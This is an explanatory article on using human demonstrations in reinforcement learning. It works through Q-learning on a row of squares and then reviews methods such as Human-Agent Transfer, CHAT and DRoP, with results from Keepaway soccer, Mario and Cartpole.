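# Using human demonstrations to shape reward or value functions in reinforcement learning

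## How demonstrations can enter reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Nobody has to show it what to do, so it can become better at the task than anyone who could have taught it. But it needs many attempts, and if success is rare, it may take a long time before it has anything to learn from.

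One remedy is to record people doing the task and give the program the recordings as a head start. The people need not be very good at the task. The program continues to collect its own reward, which determines which behaviour is best, so it can learn to outperform them. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) credits Stefan Schaal with naming this combination "reinforcement learning from demonstration".

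### States, actions and values

The learner is the program being trained. At each step it is in some state, such as a position on a game board or a set of sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each possible action.

The learner's aim, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets it out, is to make the expected discounted sum of future rewards as large as possible:

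r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each extra step the learner has to wait. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show why a value between the two extremes is useful. Only the reward from the next move counts when γ = 0. With γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the total reward, so moving away from the goal looks as good as moving towards it.

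The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of future reward from that state. A Q-value is the same expected sum after taking a given action in that state. A learner with the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

### Five squares in a row

In a simple example, a learner moves along a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It starts at square 1 and can move left or right, though moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Entering square 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete attempt). Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

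Working backwards gives the optimal values. One move from square 4 earns the reward, so square 4 is worth 1. The best move from square 3 gives no reward and leads to square 4, so square 3 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Square 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and square 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

We calculate Q-values the same way. At square 3, moving right leads to square 4 and has a Q-value of 0.9. Moving left leads to square 2, where the best possible return is 0.81, so moving left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

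| Square | Optimal value | Q-value of right | Q-value of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The learner knows none of this at the start. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, begins with arbitrary estimates, usually 0, and corrects one of them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

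The learner took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and one based on this latest step, and the learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose the estimate for moving right from square 3 is 0.5, the best estimate at square 4 is 1, and α is 0.1. The learner moves right and receives a reward of 0. The estimate based on this step is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the gap is 0.4 and the old estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.4 to 0.54.

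A learner that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one, so it has to explore. It usually does this by taking a random action with some small probability and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the way a Q-learning learner chooses actions during training determines which estimates it updates, but not the values they converge towards. This matters a good deal for demonstrations. The learner reaches the optimal Q-values as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably.

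A human can therefore guide the learner's actions without distorting what it learns. This guarantee holds when the Q-values are stored in a table. Large tasks need a neural network instead, and Murphy describes how training the network on actions that another policy chose can make its estimates grow without bound.

### Why sparse reward is slow

A sparse reward, like the one in the row of squares, is zero almost everywhere. While all the estimates are 0, no update changes them until the learner reaches square 5. Moving at random, it takes 20 moves on average to get there, against a minimum of 4. That is tolerable, but with 101 squares the average is 10,100 moves. If every wrong move sent the learner back to the start, a row of only 21 squares would take more than two million moves on average.

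The learner also needs more episodes after first finding the reward to update its estimates for the earlier squares. The first success changes only the estimate for moving right from square 4. If the learner then walks straight to the goal each time, the next episode changes the estimate at square 3, the one after that changes square 2, and so on back to the start. Murphy tabulates the same pattern for a nearly identical row of squares.

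The problem is worse for robots, because a robot can miss a goal entirely. *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, by Brys and Taylor, reproduces results from a robot that William Smart and Leslie Kaelbling simulated in 2002. The robot started facing its goal, with no obstacles in the way, and steered at random. From one metre away, 46.2% of runs reached the goal within a week of simulated time. From three metres, only 18.7% did, and those runs took 6.54 hours on average, with no reward until they reached the goal.

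### Demonstrations and cloned policies

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the action taken in each. The demonstrator is typically a person who controls the robot or game character with a joystick or keyboard while software logs every step, but it can also be a hand-written controller. In the row of squares, a perfect demonstration is four moves right. A clumsier demonstrator might go right, right, left, right, right, right, turning back once at square 3.

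The most direct way to use such recordings is to fit a policy to them by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. For a policy π that assigns probabilities to actions, training minimizes the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which pushes the policy to give high probability to the demonstrator's actions. The resulting cloned policy can be a neural network or a short list of if-then rules, and fitting it requires no reward or trial and error.

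A clone copies the demonstrator's mistakes because the recording doesn't mark them as mistakes. At square 3, the clumsy demonstrator moved left once, away from the goal, and right once, so a perfectly fitted clone moves left there half the time. It needs six moves on average to reach the goal, as many as the demonstrator took.

The other weakness is coverage. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability* (Taylor, Suay and Chernova, 2011) notes that demonstrations usually visit only a small part of the possible states. Santana explains how this turns small errors into large ones. When the clone drifts slightly off the demonstrator's path into a state that the recordings barely cover, it guesses badly and drifts further. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by having the demonstrator label the states the clone actually reaches. That improves coverage, but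 the labels are still only as good as the person supplying them. To exceed the demonstrator's skill, the learner has to try actions itself and observe the rewards.

### Where a demonstration can go in

Bignold and colleagues distinguish three stages at which outside information can influence a learner: when it receives its reward, when it processes what it has learned, and when it selects an action. At these stages, demonstrations can influence the reward, the value estimates and the choice of action.

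Demonstrations can influence action choice through a cloned policy that picks some of the learner's moves. Even the clone of the clumsy demonstrator reaches square 5 in six moves on average, compared with 20 for random movement, so the learner finds the reward early and can start learning from it through its ordinary updates. Taylor and colleagues' Human-Agent Transfer can work this way, using rules extracted from a few minutes of human play. Bad advice here mostly wastes time, as long as the learner also tries other actions.

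Changing the reward is riskier. The task reward defines success, and a shaping reward is added to it to guide learning. Tim Brys and colleagues (2015) built a shaping reward from demonstrations, encouraging the learner to act as the demonstrator had acted in similar states. But a learner maximises whatever reward it receives. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing program that receives a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of winning the match. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding changes in a number assigned to each state. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses this kind of shaping, with a bonus built from a few demonstrations and earlier experience, and reports much faster learning even when the demonstrations were highly suboptimal.

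The last place demonstrations can enter is the value estimates. Q-learning can update from moves that anyone made, so a learner can train on recordings that include the rewards before it makes any moves itself. If it replays the perfect demonstration four times with a learning rate of 1, its estimates for moving right become 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 from square 4 back to square 1, which are the optimal values. The demonstration contains no left moves, however, so it gives the learner no information about moving left. Smart and Kaelbling's robot also learned passively at first, while a person drove, then took over the controls and kept learning.

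### Who decides what counts as success

Several related methods also learn from people and are easy to confuse. They differ in whether the agent's performance is still measured by a task reward that is independent of the human's behaviour. Brys and Taylor describe the reward as the ground truth and the demonstrations as a heuristic bias.

Pure imitation has no task reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides it into cloning, which copies the behaviour directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the hidden objective behind the behaviour. A learner can then train by trial and error on the inferred reward, but that reward is based only on the demonstrations. If the clumsy demonstrator turns back at square 3 on every run, the inferred reward may well favour a second visit to square 3, and there is no task reward to correct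 the error.

TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learns from human evaluations instead of demonstrations. A person watches the learner and scores its behaviour as it happens, and the system learns to predict those scores and chooses actions predicted to score well. When TAMER is used alone, the person's approval is the goal. Knox and Stone later combined the predicted scores with an ordinary task reward, so the goal no longer depended only on approval, though the person still provided scores rather than demonstrations.

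Keeping a task reward doesn't help if the reward is wrong. Gammelli and colleagues observe that a good reward can be very hard to write, that learners exploit mistakes in it, and that free exploration around people or expensive machinery can be dangerous. These are good reasons to prefer plain imitation for some tasks. But when a trustworthy reward exists, as in most games and in tasks with a checkable end state, discarding it removes the means of detecting the demonstrator's mistakes.

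### Three ways to measure the benefit

Jumpstart is the difference in initial performance between a learner given prior knowledge and one without it. Total reward over training is the area under the learning curve, which plots performance against training time. Final performance is the learner's performance at the end of training. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the invented curves below, learner D has demonstrations and learner P has none.

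```
success rate (%)
 90 |                          P
 80 |                     P
 70 |                D    D    D
 60 |           D    P
 50 |      D
 40 | D
 30 |           P
 20 |
 10 |      P
  0 | P
    +----------------------------
      0    1    2    3    4    5   hours of training
```

D has a jumpstart of 40 points, and its six readings add up to 360, against 270 for P. Yet D finishes at 70% and P at 90%, perhaps because D never stopped copying a mediocre demonstrator. The totals also depend on when the experiment stops. If both learners hold their last level for five more hours, P overtakes D by 720 to 710. D might still be the better choice on a physical robot, where every early failure takes time and may damage hardware, but it would be hard to justify in a simulator, where failures do little harm.

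Real results disagree in the same way. Taylor and colleagues tried three ways of using the same 20 demonstrated episodes in simulated robot soccer, where the score is how many seconds a team keeps the ball. Each did best on a different measure. The first had the best jumpstart, meaning its initial advantage over a learner without demonstrations, at 0.57 seconds. The second had the highest total, 411 against 380 for the learner without demonstrations. The third started 0.29 seconds below that learner but had the best final score, 16.0 seconds against 14.3. This was the only final score that differed significantly from that of the learner without demonstrations.

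## Transferring rules learned from human play

The three soccer methods are variants of Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), which Taylor and colleagues introduced in 2011. First, a person records demonstrations by doing the task with the learner's controls. A rule-learning program then condenses the demonstrations into a short list of if-then rules, which is a cloned policy in readable form. Finally, the learner practises by reinforcement learning, with the rules biasing its choices. The demonstrator is not involved in this stage, and the learner can end up with a policy that contradicts the rules.

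### Why rules

HAT adapts Rule Transfer, a method for moving knowledge between two programs. Taylor and Stone (2007) had tried it on the same soccer game in *Cross-Domain Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*. One learner masters an easy task, and a rule learner summarises its behaviour. The researchers then translate the rules into the variables and actions of a harder task, where a second learner uses them. In their main easy task, Ringworld, a player on a grid ran from a pursuer. Standing still corresponded to holding the ball in soccer, and running to the nearer or farther of two targets corresponded to passing to the nearer or farther teammate. Under one translated rule, the player passed to the farther teammate if an opponent was within 4 metres, no opponent was within 12.8 metres of that teammate, and the passing angle was at least 36 degrees.

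In HAT, a person takes the place of the first learner. The person and the learner play the same game, so no translation step is needed, but software can't copy Q-values from a person as it can from another program. Taylor and colleagues point out that people would probably be unable to give a complete and consistent set of values, and would soon lose patience with rating large numbers of states and actions. People also see the game differently from the learner. The soccer demonstrator watched an animated pitch, while the learner received 13 numbers. The rule learner avoids both problems by pairing those 13 numbers with the demonstrator's choice at that moment, so it needs no information about what the demonstrator saw or why they acted.

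Any program that learns to map states to actions could do this job. Taylor and Stone chose rules because they are quick to learn and people can read them, but noted that a neural network would work in principle.

### Four rules from a few minutes of soccer

In the soccer game Keepaway, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a square of 20 by 20 metres. An episode ends when a taker wins the ball or it leaves the square. The keeper with the ball chooses whether to hold it, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one, and hand-written code controls everyone else. The 13 state variables are 11 distances and two passing angles, and the simulator adds noise to what the players sense and do. The reward is 1 for every tenth of a second that the ball stays in play. Because this reward is frequent, the experiment tests whether demonstrations can speed up a learner that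 would learn the task without them.

In *Keepaway Soccer*, Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues timed three simple strategies on a pitch of this size. Players kept the ball for an average of 3.4 seconds when they always held it, 7.5 seconds when they chose actions at random, and 8.3 seconds when they followed a hand-written strategy. Taylor and colleagues' first demonstrator, subject A, had years of research experience with the game and averaged 10.4 seconds over 20 episodes. Taylor and colleagues report that the recording took under 3 minutes, but 20 episodes of that average length total about three and a half minutes.

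The rule learner reduced this recording to four rules, listed below with the benchmark's variable names in place of variable numbers. The first taker is the one closer to the ball, and a passing angle is the smallest angle between a teammate and any taker, as seen from the keeper with the ball.

```
IF   passing angle to nearer teammate is 74.84 to 76.26 degrees
     and first taker is within 5.99 m of the centre
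THEN pass to nearer teammate

ELSE IF passing angle to nearer teammate is at least 53.97 degrees
     and second taker is within 5.91 m of the centre
     and keeper with the ball is at least 8.45 m from the centre
     and second taker is within 7.06 m of that keeper
THEN pass to nearer teammate

ELSE IF first taker is within 4.84 m of the centre
     and keeper with the ball is at least 7.33 m from the centre
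     and passing angle to farther teammate is at least 43.66 degrees
     and second taker is within 5.57 m of that keeper
THEN pass to farther teammate

ELSE hold
```

Most of this is sensible soccer, in which a player passes when the takers close in and a passing lane is open. The first rule is odd because it applies only within a 1.4-degree window, and it was probably fitted to a few moments in the recording.

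Taylor and colleagues report an accuracy of over 87% in cross-validation, which fits rules to part of the recording and tests them on the rest. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the keeper held the ball whenever the demonstrator pressed nothing. If holds make up most of the recorded actions, a list consisting only of the last line would also score well. Suay (2016), whose thesis describes the experiment, adds that following the rules without further learning gave poor results. The list misses many edge cases and fails in states far from those in the recording.

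### Three ways to use the rules

The keepers learned with Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the learner actually takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. While the rules choose some of the learner's actions, Sarsa therefore estimates the value of a policy that includes the rules. This effect disappears only as the rules' influence does.

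**Value bonus** adds a constant B to the Q-value of whichever action the rules select:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B if the rules select a in state s, and Q(s, a) otherwise

Taylor and colleagues set B to 10 and made the learner obey the rules for the first 100 episodes. After that, the learner chose the action with the highest score, except when exploring at random. Because the reward is 1 per tenth of a second, a bonus of 10 is worth one second of possession.

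Taylor and colleagues describe the bonus as equivalent to starting the learner with higher Q-values for the rules' actions, which experience can then correct. Suppose holding the ball is really worth 80 and passing 85, and the rules select "hold". With a bonus of 10, holding starts at 90, so the learner holds. Each time it does, the update moves the estimate towards 80. At their learning rate of 0.05, the estimate drops below 85 after 14 updates, and the learner starts to pass. With a bonus of 50, this takes 45 updates. Real training is messier because the inflated estimates also affect one another.

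Taylor and Stone tried bonuses from 1 to 50 when transferring rules from a partly trained soccer player to a new one. Without rules, the learners finished at 19.4 seconds after 40 simulated hours, on a somewhat larger pitch. With a bonus of 10 they finished at 18.4 seconds, and with a bonus of 50 at only 13.9. A large bonus can clearly do harm for as long as most experiments last, though whether it can mislead a learner permanently depends on how it enters the updates.

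**Extra action** adds a fourth option, "follow the rules", to the hold and the two passes. The learner must take this option for the first 100 episodes, so it learns the value of following the rules while the ordinary actions still have their starting values of 0. After those episodes, it therefore keeps choosing the fourth option at first. Random exploration then reveals states in which an ordinary action does better, and the learner can learn to follow the rules in one part of the pitch and ignore them in another.

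Much of the initial gain comes from the compulsory period. In Taylor and Stone's soccer-to-soccer test, learners with the extra action but no compulsory period began at 7.6 seconds, barely above the 7.0 of learners without rules. With 100 compulsory episodes, they began at 14.0 seconds.

**Probabilistic policy reuse**, an idea that Taylor and colleagues took from Fernando Fernández and Manuela Veloso, draws lots at every decision:

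- with probability ψ, follow the rules
- with probability ε, take a random action
- with the remaining probability, 1 − ψ − ε, take the action with the highest Q-value

The probability ψ shrinks on a schedule, so the rules lose influence whether or not the learner has found them faulty. Taylor and colleagues used ε = 0.10 and report ψ = 0.999 as the best of five settings. As starting probabilities, these would add up to more than 1, so 0.999 is more likely the factor that multiplies ψ after each episode. If so, ψ halves about every 690 episodes, or roughly every two simulated hours at the start of training.

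In some trials with the other methods, Taylor and colleagues saw learners start well but then improve less than usual, which they attributed to a local optimum. They never saw this with policy reuse, and they used policy reuse for all their comparisons of demonstrators. Later versions of HAT also account for how confident the classifier is in each state.

### What the rules were worth

Taylor and colleagues ran 10 independent trials of each method, and each trial lasted 30 simulated hours. The total is the sum of the average episode lengths at every hour of training.

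| Method | Jumpstart (s) | Final episode length (s) | Total | Hours to reach 14 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | – | 14.3 | 380 | 13.5 |
| Value bonus | 0.57 | 15.1 | 401 | 10.1 |
| Extra action | −0.29 | 16.0 | 407 | 8.57 |
| Probabilistic policy reuse | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 | 7.9 |

The clearest gain is in learning speed. With policy reuse, the keepers reached 14-second episodes after 7.9 simulated hours instead of 13.5, so a few minutes of human play saved 5.6 hours of simulated training. This was around 28 minutes of real time on the researchers' computers, which ran 30 simulated hours in about two and a half real ones. The saving would matter far more on a physical robot.

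All three totals were significantly higher than the baseline. The difference between 411 and 380 means that episodes lasted about one second longer on average over all of training. The extra action and policy reuse had slightly negative jumpstarts, which fits Suay's remark that the rules alone perform badly.

All the learners also outplayed the demonstrator's 10.4 seconds. HAT can't take much credit for that, since the learner without demonstrations did so too.

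### Comparing demonstrators

Two more people then recorded 20 episodes each. Subject B was new to Keepaway but practised for about 100 games first, while Subject C, an expert in learning from demonstration, practised for 10 games. Taylor and colleagues also pooled the 10 longest episodes from each of A and C, did the same with the 10 shortest, and drew 10 of A's episodes at random to test the effect of halving the data.

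The researchers handicapped subject B to get bad demonstrations. In one condition, the simulator ran at about five times normal speed. In the other, B could hold the ball or pass to the nearer teammate, but could not pass to the farther one. Every learner in the table below used policy reuse except the one without demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Average demonstrated episode (s) | Jumpstart (s) | Final (s) | Total |
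|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.3 | 380 |
| A | 10.4 | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 |
| A, half the episodes | 7.5 | −2.23 | 15.8 | 407 |
| B | 10.5 | 3.35 | 15.7 | 423 |
| B at five times speed | 4.3 | −2.37 | 16.0 | 401 |
| B without the long pass | 5.2 | −1.26 | 16.0 | 404 |
| C | 11.3 | 0.15 | 16.2 | 424 |
| A and C, longest episodes | 17.6 | 2.15 | 15.7 | 431 |
| A and C, shortest episodes | 4.6 | 0.37 | 16.1 | 419 |

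The final scores hardly depend on the demonstrator. They all lie between 15.2 and 16.2 seconds, and the learner that used all the episodes of subject A, the most experienced player, scored lowest. Both handicapped sets led to 16.0 seconds, slightly more than B's normal play did, but not significantly. This is what one would hope for from policy reuse, since by the end the learner has largely stopped using the rules and its performance depends on its own experience.

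The early results vary much more. Subjects A and B kept the ball for almost the same time, yet B's rules gave a jumpstart of 3.35 seconds and A's gave none. The shortest episodes from A and C produced a better start than A's full set, even though the episodes in the full set were more than twice as long on average. So the quality of the play is a poor guide to the quality of the rules. A short list of rules may capture one person's style but miss most of another's, though Taylor and colleagues leave open why B's jumpstart was so large.

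Halving A's data reduced the jumpstart by almost two seconds and significantly lowered the total, so they also suggest that quantity may matter more than quality. But the 10 episodes they happened to draw were also worse, averaging 7.5 seconds against 10.4 for the full set, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality.

Pooling two people's play did no harm, even though some players like to hold the ball and others pass often. The longest episodes from A and C gave the highest total. This is probably the most useful practical result in the set, because long episodes are easy to select when the task reward is available to rank them.

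### Does any demonstration help?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that "any demonstration is beneficial". Their results for total reward support this, since all eight sets of demonstrations beat learning without any by a statistically significant margin. But four of the eight sets gave the learner a worse start than no demonstrations, so the claim fails on jumpstart, which matters most on physical robots.

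The sample is also small. Ten trials with one recording measure how much the learner's training varies, but not how much people differ. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, limiting their claims of significance to the three subjects. They hope HAT will suit non-expert users, but the study gives little support for this because none of the subjects was an ordinary beginner. Two were researchers in a relevant field, and the third had played 100 practice games.

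The results for the handicapped demonstrations are hard to explain, because B kept the ball for only 4.3 and 5.2 seconds, less time than Stone and colleagues' random strategy. Imitating this play may have helped because bad play still contains some good decisions, or because any consistent behaviour, human or not, takes the learner to useful states that random choices miss. A run with an arbitrary rule list, such as "always hold", would help to tell these explanations apart, but the experiment didn't include one. Every comparison also uses the same baseline total of 380, so if those baseline runs were unlucky, all eight sets of demonstrations would look good.

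Taylor and Stone's earlier results gave some reason for doubt. In their soccer-to-soccer test, a value bonus of 10 raised initial performance from 7.0 to 13.0 seconds, but the total over 40 hours was 686, against 688 without rules. Using the rules through an extra action instead also gave a total of 688. Rules from Ringworld raised the total from 757 to as much as 842, while rules from Knight Joust, a cruder grid game, improved only initial performance. The rules in these tests came from trained programs, so poor human play can't explain the missing gains.

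Suay, Brys and colleagues, a team that included all three of HAT's inventors, ran the most direct test outside soccer in 2016. In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they compared HAT with several other methods in a maze and in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. They used the value bonus, with 10 demonstrations for each task.

In the maze, the learner lost one point per step. HAT scored −165 in its first episode, against −3,730 for the plain learner, but this large jumpstart didn't last. As HAT followed the rules, the step penalties lowered its value estimates for the actions it was taking, so untried actions began to look better. It left a good path, found that the alternatives were worse, and had to work its way back. HAT overtook the demonstrator after 135 episodes, later than the plain learner, which did so after 110. The two learners'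 total scores over 150 episodes were not significantly different.

HAT did worse in Mario, where it was slightly ahead of plain Q-learning for the first 250 episodes and behind for the remaining 19,750. It earned 13.25 million points in total, compared with 20.10 million for Q-learning, a highly significant difference. It finished at 867 points per episode, compared with 1,410 for Q-learning and 1,224 for the demonstrator. Suay and colleagues call the final gap significant too, but their test gives a p-value of 0.72, so only the loss in total reward is well supported.

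Mario has 27 state variables to Keepaway's 13, and Suay suggests that rule learning may become less useful at that size. This seems plausible, since a few rules can sum up when to pass a ball, but it is harder to see how they could sum up a whole Mario level with enemies, pits and coins. The value bonus may also be partly to blame. Taylor and colleagues had already found policy reuse more dependable, and its fading ψ would at least have limited how long bad rules could do damage. HAT also compares poorly with later methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Through Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) reports faster learning from fewer demonstrations with a bonus based on similarity to the demonstrator's behaviour.

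The claim therefore holds for eight sets of demonstrations from three people, in one game and with one way of using the rules. It does not hold for human demonstrations in general, because Mario is a counterexample.

### When the recording has no actions

HAT requires the demonstrator's action in each state, but many recordings don't include actions. An instructional video, for example, shows a person's movements but not the commands that would produce them in a robot. *Human–agent transfer from observations* (Banerjee and Racharla, 2020) introduces state-only HAT, which extends the method to recordings that contain only states.

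The learner has to infer the missing actions from its own experience. It spends a first batch of episodes on ordinary reinforcement learning and logs each state, the action it took and the next state. It then trains an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action taken between two successive states. In the row of five squares, only a move to the right leads from square 3 to square 4, and the model can learn this from a little exploration. If the recording shows the demonstrator on square 3 and then on square 4, the model fills in "right".

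Once the model has labelled the whole recording, the method proceeds as HAT does. A classifier learns to predict the demonstrator's actions, and the learner follows its predictions with a probability ψ that shrinks over time. After each later batch of episodes, the learner retrains the model on its latest experience, relabels the recording and retrains the classifier. The labels improve as the learner reaches states it hadn't visited before.

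Banerjee and Racharla tested this on four small control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, with 10 demonstration episodes for each task. The demonstrator was the baseline learner's fully trained policy, not a human, despite the method's name. The state-only version outperformed the baseline during training. Ordinary HAT had the better jumpstart, as expected, because it received the true actions. The experiments show that a learner can recover the missing actions from clean, low-dimensional states recorded from a competent program, but video of a person would be a much harder test.

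A second experiment revealed a problem with HAT. Performance during training includes moves chosen by the demonstrator's policy, so it can overstate how well the learner plays. Banerjee and Racharla saved the learner's own policy at intervals and ran each copy for 1,000 episodes without help. Measured this way, both versions of HAT improved more slowly than the baseline, even though they had scored higher during training.

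Their explanation is that the demonstrator's policy keeps the learner within a small set of good states, so it doesn't learn what to do anywhere else. In the two tasks with continuous actions, the learner adjusted its own policy only after moves it had chosen itself. It makes few of those while ψ is high, which may be a further cause.

The finding also affects how to interpret the soccer totals, because under policy reuse part of the total reward came from following the rules, particularly in the early hours. The final scores better reflect what the keepers themselves had learned, and they were 0.9 to 1.9 seconds higher than those from learning without demonstrations.

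## Deciding when to follow the human and when to follow the learner

A cloned policy produces an action in every state, even those the demonstrator never reached. HAT's soccer rules, for example, default to "hold" whenever no other rule applies. Policy reuse then follows this guess with the same probability ψ as a choice the demonstrator made many times. A learner should do better if it follows the clone only in some states.

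One can decide by measuring how confidently a model trained to imitate the human predicts the human's next action, or by measuring how much reward comes from following the human. These measures can conflict. A soccer player who always holds the ball until an opponent takes it is easy to predict but plays badly. A good player who passes to either of two teammates at random is hard to predict, though both passes may work.

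### How sure the clone is

*Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (Wang and Taylor, 2017) adds a measure of the clone's confidence to HAT and calls the result CHAT. Wang and Taylor say a clone may choose badly because the demonstrator is unskilled or inconsistent, because the classifier groups together states that need different actions, or because the recording doesn't cover the current state. Measuring confidence can help with all of these except lack of skill, since a clone can have high confidence in a mistake the demonstrator makes consistently.

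At each decision, CHAT works as follows:

- With probability ψ, compute the clone's confidence in each action. If the highest confidence reaches a threshold T, take that action. Otherwise take a default action, which is either doing nothing or moving at random.
- With probability 1 − ψ, ignore the clone and act on the Q-values, with the usual random exploration.

As in HAT, ψ shrinks during training. When confidence is low, the method uses the default action rather than the learner's own best estimate, so only ψ determines when the learner takes over.

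Wang and Taylor tried three classifiers. A neural network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen action, and a decision tree's confidence is the share of training examples that the relevant branch classifies correctly. The third classifier, a Gaussian model, fits bell-shaped clusters to the states in which the demonstrator took each action, and its confidence falls towards zero as states get farther from those clusters. It is the best suited to detecting unfamiliar states, because a network or tree can be confident far from any recorded example.

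The Keepaway test of the Gaussian version used 20 episodes in each of four styles. One human player supplied three of the styles, including a deliberately inconsistent one and a "novice" one that lasted about as long as random play. The player therefore seems to have been pretending to be a novice, and a real beginner might make less regular mistakes.

| Demonstrations | Average episode (s) | HAT jumpstart (s) | CHAT jumpstart (s) |
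|---|---|---|---|
| Human, passes only when pressed | 10.5 | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Human, varied and inconsistent | 10.1 | 1.76 | 3.37 |
| Human, novice | 7.45 | 1.13 | 3.49 |
| Trained program | 10.1 | 3.18 | 4.55 |

HAT's jumpstart depended heavily on the human's style, while CHAT's hardly changed from one style to another. A stronger version of HAT with two decision trees raised the novice jumpstart only to 1.44 seconds. Over 20 hours of training with the first style, CHAT's total reward was 290.4, compared with 270.3 for HAT and 219.8 without demonstrations.

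CHAT's classifier was slightly worse than HAT's at predicting the novice's actions (84% against 86%), so more accurate imitation can't explain CHAT's gain. The gain probably came from ignoring uncertain predictions, though the default action may also have helped. Wang and Taylor fitted clusters only to the two passes, because holding made up about 70% of the recorded actions. If holding was also the default, their learner passed only in states that closely resembled those where the human had passed. The experiment doesn't test how well such cautious passing works with arbitrary passing rules.

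CHAT did less well in Mario. The demonstrator played for about 15 minutes and averaged 1,876 points. CHAT started significantly better than HAT, but its learners stayed below the demonstrator's average throughout training. They scored lower when the researchers switched the clone off, so part of their performance still came from the clone.

The threshold also needs tuning. Wang and Taylor used 0.9 in soccer and 0.8 in Mario. With a low threshold, the clone often departs from what the demonstrator would do, while with a high one it rarely chooses an action. Combining five thresholds by a weighted vote beat the best single threshold in soccer, but took about five times as much computation.

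### How well following the human pays

The same researchers' next method, DRoP (Dynamic Reuse of Prior), uses the learner's own rewards to measure whether the advice is any good. Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, keep two numbers for each state: one for following the clone and one for following the learner's Q-values. They call these numbers confidences, but they are really estimates of future reward. After each move, DRoP updates the number for whichever source chose it:

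C(s) ← (1 − F) C(s) + F [ r + γ C(s′) ]

For the learner, F is the ordinary learning rate α. For the clone, F is α multiplied by the clone's certainty about its prediction, so uncertain advice changes the estimate more slowly. This method has no threshold to tune and no schedule for shrinking ψ.

In the version that worked best overall, the learner usually follows the source with the higher number. With probability ε, it draws lots instead. It divides both numbers by the larger of their absolute values, giving p for the clone and q for the learner, and follows the clone with probability

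(tanh p + 1) / (tanh p + tanh q + 2)

The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. If following the clone has a value of 5 and following the learner has a value of 10, then p = 0.5 and q = 1, and the draw selects the clone 45% of the time. Wang and Taylor describe this probability as almost zero when the clone's value is very low, but the formula never gives less than 12%. Even so, with their ε of 0.1, a useless clone chooses only about 1% of the moves.

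The demonstrators in the DRoP experiments were all programs, ranging from random to skilled. In Cartpole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. "Clone use" is the share of moves the clone still chose at the end of training.

| Task | Demonstrator's score | Jumpstart | Final score | Clone use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | none | – | 951 | – |
| Cartpole | 15 (random) | −5 | 942 | 2% |
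| Cartpole | 217 | 153 | 1,453 | 12% |
| Cartpole | 821 | 303 | 2,411 | 32% |
| Mario | none | – | 1,569 | – |
| Mario | −245 (random) | −52 | 1,552 | 1% |
| Mario | 315 | 336 | 1,582 | 8% |
| Mario | 1,512 | 906 | 1,779 | 28% |

Random demonstrations made the start slightly worse, but the learner soon used them very little and finished close to the baseline. Better demonstrators led to better final scores, unlike in the HAT soccer experiments. Some of this gain came from the clone, which was still choosing about 30% of the moves in the best runs.

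With the best demonstrators, DRoP had a higher total reward than CHAT in both tasks, though CHAT had a better jumpstart in Mario. HAT again had a lower total reward in Mario than learning without demonstrations (25,223 against 27,141).

The clone's estimates can also show where more demonstrations would help. In another Mario test, one of the researchers recorded 20 episodes. After 1,000 episodes of training, DRoP requested short demonstrations of 20 actions wherever the estimated value of following the clone was below average. The requested set took 348 seconds of play instead of 623 and raised the jumpstart from 862 to 1,214. The final scores were closer, at 1,736 and 1,684. This is a promising use of a person's time, but the test involved only one expert.

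### What the convergence argument assumes

Wang and Taylor argue that even bad demonstrations can't harm what DRoP eventually learns. They reason that the clone never changes, so the reward from following it is fixed, and DRoP's estimate of that reward converges to the true value. This requires the learner to keep trying the clone's advice, which it does because DRoP occasionally chooses at random whether to follow the clone.

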